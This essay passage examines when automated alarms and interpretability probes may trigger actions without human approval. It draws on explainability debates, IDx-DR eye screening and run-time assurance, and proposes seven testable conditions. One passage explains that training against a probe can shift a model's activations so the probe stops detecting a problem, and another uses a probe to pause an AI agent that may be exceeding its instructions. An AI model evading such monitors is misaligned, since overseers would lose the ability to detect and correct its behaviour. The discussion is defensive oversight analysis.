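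Their reply is convincing, though it covers less than the title suggests. They limit their case to methods such as LIME and SHAP, which approximate a model after the fact. It has less force against the test suggested for the bank, which reruns the model with one fact changed. They would still allow opaque models, but propose a presumption in favour of interpretable ones that a developer could overcome with evidence. They would also accept some loss of accuracy in fields such as organ allocation and criminal justice. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still describes after-the-fact explanations as unstable and only partly faithful.

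Holm considers what a doctor needs in order to answer for a decision. Suppose an AI recommends removing both of a patient's breasts to treat her cancer. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate, but not why this treatment should work better than the alternatives. They can't properly decide together without that information. The system's accuracy also can't show how much she values an activity that the treatment would end.

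This is a good argument against automating decisions that depend on a patient's values. It hardly applies to whether a nurse opens a message within ten minutes, since hardly any patient would want a possible stroke to wait. Holm accepts that tested accuracy can be enough for some decisions that doctor and patient don't need to make together.

### Whether people are equally opaque

Some philosophers think it's unfair to demand reasons from software when people can't reliably give their own. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the equal opacity argument. Its supporters cite experiments in which people chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures. Most participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

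Peters answers that giving a reason affects what people do afterwards. In follow-up experiments, participants kept choosing the face they had defended. Similarly, a manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will face criticism if she ignores experience the next day, so she has a reason to keep her later decisions consistent with that explanation. An explanation algorithm doesn't influence the model in this way. If it attributes a prediction to someone's age when the model used ethnicity, the model will go on using ethnicity.

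The answer shows that human reasons can become truer over time, but not that human decisions are better. Participants in the follow-ups stuck to a choice that the experimenter had planted, so their consistency was not a sign of good judgment. Peters does not claim that people are always more transparent, and knows of no study that compares how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions. On this account, an automatic system lacks someone who is bound by the stated reason. Its operator can fill that role by publishing the rule for the alarm, checking that the software follows it, and correcting the software when it doesn't.

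### What the public prefers

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated how important it was for an AI to be explainable even if it performed accurately. The average rating was about 3.7 out of 5 in representative samples from both countries, and ratings were higher for decisions with high stakes or scarce resources. In an earlier sample, explainability mattered about as much to people when the AI only made a recommendation as when it made the decision. They evidently thought people still needed to understand the system even when a human had the final say.

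The preference reversed when explanation came at the expense of accuracy. In a representative sample of 1,344 Americans, respondents placed themselves closer to accuracy on a scale between the two, by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. High stakes strengthened this preference slightly. The scale ran from a completely accurate AI that nobody can explain to a fully explainable one that is "not at all accurate", and few real choices are that stark. Nussberger and colleagues also suggest that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have inflated its appeal. The survey supports putting accuracy first when the two conflict, but it does not show that someone who has been refused treatment would accept accuracy in place of a reason.

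### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

Medicine already has a system that acts without a human check. Diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, can lead to blindness. Screening catches it early, but according to the FDA about half of Americans with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year. In April 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, software that decides from photographs of the retina whether to refer a patient, without a clinician interpreting the pictures or the result.

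The pivotal trial, which Abràmoff and colleagues published that year, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures after a few hours' training. The software's output was an instruction either to see an eye doctor because of more than mild retinopathy or to repeat the test in 12 months. Specialist photographers separately took more detailed images of the same eyes, and expert graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin judged them. The researchers had set two targets in advance: a detection rate above 85 percent and a specificity above 82.5 percent. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom a test correctly clears.

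Both results were available for 819 participants.

| Software's instruction | More than mild retinopathy | No more than mild retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| See an eye doctor | 173 | 65 |
| Repeat in 12 months | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The detection rate was 87.4 percent and the specificity 89.5 percent. The researchers had recruited extra patients at high risk, and after correcting for this they reported 87.2 and 90.7 percent. Both estimates exceeded their targets, although the 95 percent interval for the detection rate had a lower bound of 81.8 percent.

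The FDA authorised the software on the basis of this measured performance and did not require a doctor to understand each result. That was defensible because the task is narrow. The software answers one question, using images from a specified camera. The FDA warned against using it for several groups, including patients with persistent vision loss and those who had received certain eye treatments. Retinopathy usually develops slowly, so the next year's test may catch some of the 25 missed cases before serious damage occurs. A patient can also see an eye doctor in the meantime.

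IDx-DR is a limited precedent. It is not entirely opaque, because it has separate detectors for signs that doctors recognise, such as small haemorrhages. Its pivotal trial also measured agreement with expert graders rather than whether patients kept their sight. A later randomised trial, ACCESS (2024), came closer to measuring benefit. All the young people offered autonomous screening at their diabetes clinic completed an eye exam, compared with 22 percent of those referred to an eye doctor as usual.

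The retinopathy trial covered the whole procedure, including inexperienced staff and poor photographs. A clinic could test a probe as thoroughly, but researchers have mostly tested probes on stored text.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers can also use run-time assurance to let a complex system act when they can't prove that it is safe. A monitor watches the complex controller and switches to a simpler backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup couldn't recover it. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup thoroughly, so they don't have to verify the complex controller to the same standard. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in 2001.

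Suppose a delivery robot moves down a hospital corridor at speed v, and its backup simply brakes with deceleration a. Braking takes a distance of v²/(2a). If the monitor checks every Δt seconds, the robot may continue towards a fixed obstacle at distance D only if

D − v·Δt ≥ v²/(2a)

At 2 metres per second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared and a check every tenth of a second, the robot needs 1 metre to stop and covers 0.2 metres between checks. It must therefore brake whenever the obstacle is less than 1.2 metres away. This rule works however badly the complex controller steers, as long as the robot can't speed up between checks.

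The American F-16 fighter has carried a related system since 2014. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot. It acts without the pilot's approval because the pilot may be unconscious and there is no time to wait. The manoeuvre lasts seconds, and the designers took great care to keep it from interfering with normal flight.

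A probe can't offer the same assurance. The robot's stopping distance follows from physics, whereas a probe's threshold is set from past cases, so the probe may miss the next one, and then the fallback never starts. A probe can therefore add protection, but the system has to be acceptable without it. The fallback still deserves the same attention as in the robot's design, because the operator can tolerate a fair number of false alarms if the fallback is nearly harmless.

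### Seven conditions and how to test them

These arguments and precedents support seven conditions for letting an interpretability output set off an action that nobody approves first.

1. **The task is narrow.** The operator can write down which cases the alarm covers, what counts as a problem, and the one action that follows. To test this, two people apply the written definition separately to the same 100 cases. If they often disagree, nobody can measure the alarm's errors reliably.

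2. **The alarm policy works on the cases it meets in use.** A threshold from a benchmark is not enough, since false alarms can exceed their limit even when the new cases come from the same benchmark. The test is a silent run on live cases, in which the software records its alarms without acting on them. People who can't see the scores then label the cases, and the operator checks the error rates overall and for each group of users.

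3. **The action itself does good.** The pneumonia case shows why a correct prediction doesn't establish this. The operator assigns flagged cases at random to the action or to the usual procedure, and compares what happens to them. The action has to repair more harm than it causes.

4. **The default is safe and reversible.** Staff trigger the action deliberately on harmless cases, including at night and with the monitor switched off, and record how long it takes to undo and what harm remains. If the action is only reversible while someone is on duty, it should run only then.

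5. **Results are at least as good as with human review.** The comparison should be with the review people actually carry out, including their tired and hurried decisions. It takes a lot of data. Suppose nurses and software both detect 90 percent of emergencies, and the clinic wants to rule out a loss of more than 5 points. By a standard approximation it needs about 565 emergencies in each group. If 2 percent of conversations are emergencies, that means some 28,000 conversations per group, although having both judge the same conversations would usually reduce the number.

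6. **Someone watches for drift.** After every update to the model, the alarm stays off until it passes a test on a fixed set of labelled cases. Between updates, staff read a random sample of cases that raised no alarm. If they read 300 and find no emergency, they can be 95 percent confident that emergencies make up less than 1 percent of such cases. In a clinic with 900 of these messages a week, that could still mean almost nine missed emergencies.

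7. **A named party answers for errors.** This party needs the authority to reverse an action, change the policy and compensate people. The operator can test the arrangement by submitting a made-up complaint and seeing who replies, how soon, and with what power. The maker of IDx-DR has accepted liability for its system's performance, so a doctor who never saw the images doesn't have to answer for them.

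None of these conditions requires anyone to explain how the model works. But whoever is responsible for an error may owe the affected person a true reason, in law or in fairness, and a score doesn't provide one. If an action requires such a reason, it needs either a system people can understand or a person who makes the decision for reasons they can state.

Developers can make a probe less reliable by training against it. If they penalise a model whenever the probe's score is high, training can lower the score by removing the problem or by shifting the activations so that the probe no longer detects it. An operator can't tell from the score which has happened. Choosing the version of a model that raises the fewest alarms has a similar but weaker effect. An operator who relies on a probe should therefore find out whether the developer used it, or one much like it, in training. If so, the probe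 needs a new test against the model's actual behaviour, and fewer alarms after training are not evidence of improvement.

### Pausing a task for review

Suppose the clinic uses an AI agent to reschedule routine appointments overnight. A probe scores each task for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, and a high score pauses the task until a member of staff reviews it. Out of 1,000 tasks a week, 10 go wrong. If the probe detects 70 percent of these and has a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, it pauses 7 bad tasks and about 20 good ones. At five minutes per task, staff spend just over two hours a week reviewing the paused tasks.

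This could meet all seven conditions. The task is narrow, and a wrongly paused appointment only waits until morning. A person reviews every paused task, so the clinic learns whether each alarm was right and can notice when the probe starts to fail. The clinic still has to read a sample of unpaused tasks to estimate how many the probe misses. The three missed tasks would have gone wrong without the probe too, so the probe makes nothing worse unless staff trust it enough to drop other checks.

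The clinic does have to verify that pausing a task doesn't change how it ends. The warnings that lowered AI agents' success rates did so by changing what the agents did next. Software that saves the agent's state and resumes from the same point should avoid this, but a login may expire during the pause, or another patient may take the slot. The clinic can test for such effects by pausing some good tasks at random and comparing their outcomes with those of similar tasks that ran without a pause. It should also exclude urgent tasks, because pausing is not a safe default when it delays an insulin prescription until morning.

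### Denying treatment

Suppose a hospital uses a probe to predict which patients won't benefit from a treatment, and software refuses the treatment to those with high scores. Of 1,000 patients, 900 would benefit. If the probe flags 80 percent of the patients who wouldn't benefit and 5 percent of those who would, the software refuses 80 patients correctly and 45 wrongly. More than a third of the refusals are mistakes, and the patients wrongly refused may get worse while they appeal.

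The hospital would also struggle to discover those mistakes, because nobody sees how a refused patient would have fared with the treatment. A silent run, with doctors treating patients as usual, would show whether the flagged patients recovered but not whether they would have recovered without the treatment. To measure the benefit of refusing, the hospital would have to treat a random selection of the patients it planned to refuse. It would have to repeat this after each update to know whether the error rate had changed. In the European Union, the hospital would have to meet the GDPR's conditions for automated decisions that use health data and give each patient an explanation, which the probe can't provide.

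The retinopathy software also issues a kind of refusal when it reports that a patient doesn't need to see an eye doctor this year. This is acceptable because the refusal expires after 12 months, a trial has measured how often it is wrong, and the patient can still seek an appointment. A refusal of treatment with these features might be defensible, but most refusals of treatment lack them.

A better design automates only the favourable decision. Buijsman describes a health insurer where software pays a claim immediately if the claim's score is high enough. An employee assesses all other claims without help from the AI, and many of these are paid too. Every rejection is therefore made by a person who can explain it. The insurer, which chose the arrangement, bears the loss from claims that the software pays by mistake.

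A hospital could approve physiotherapy in the same way, with a clinician deciding the doubtful cases without seeing the score. This would work poorly for chemotherapy, because unnecessary chemotherapy does serious harm. It would also work poorly for scarce treatments. If ten patients need a kidney and only one is available, software that approves one patient also refuses the other nine.
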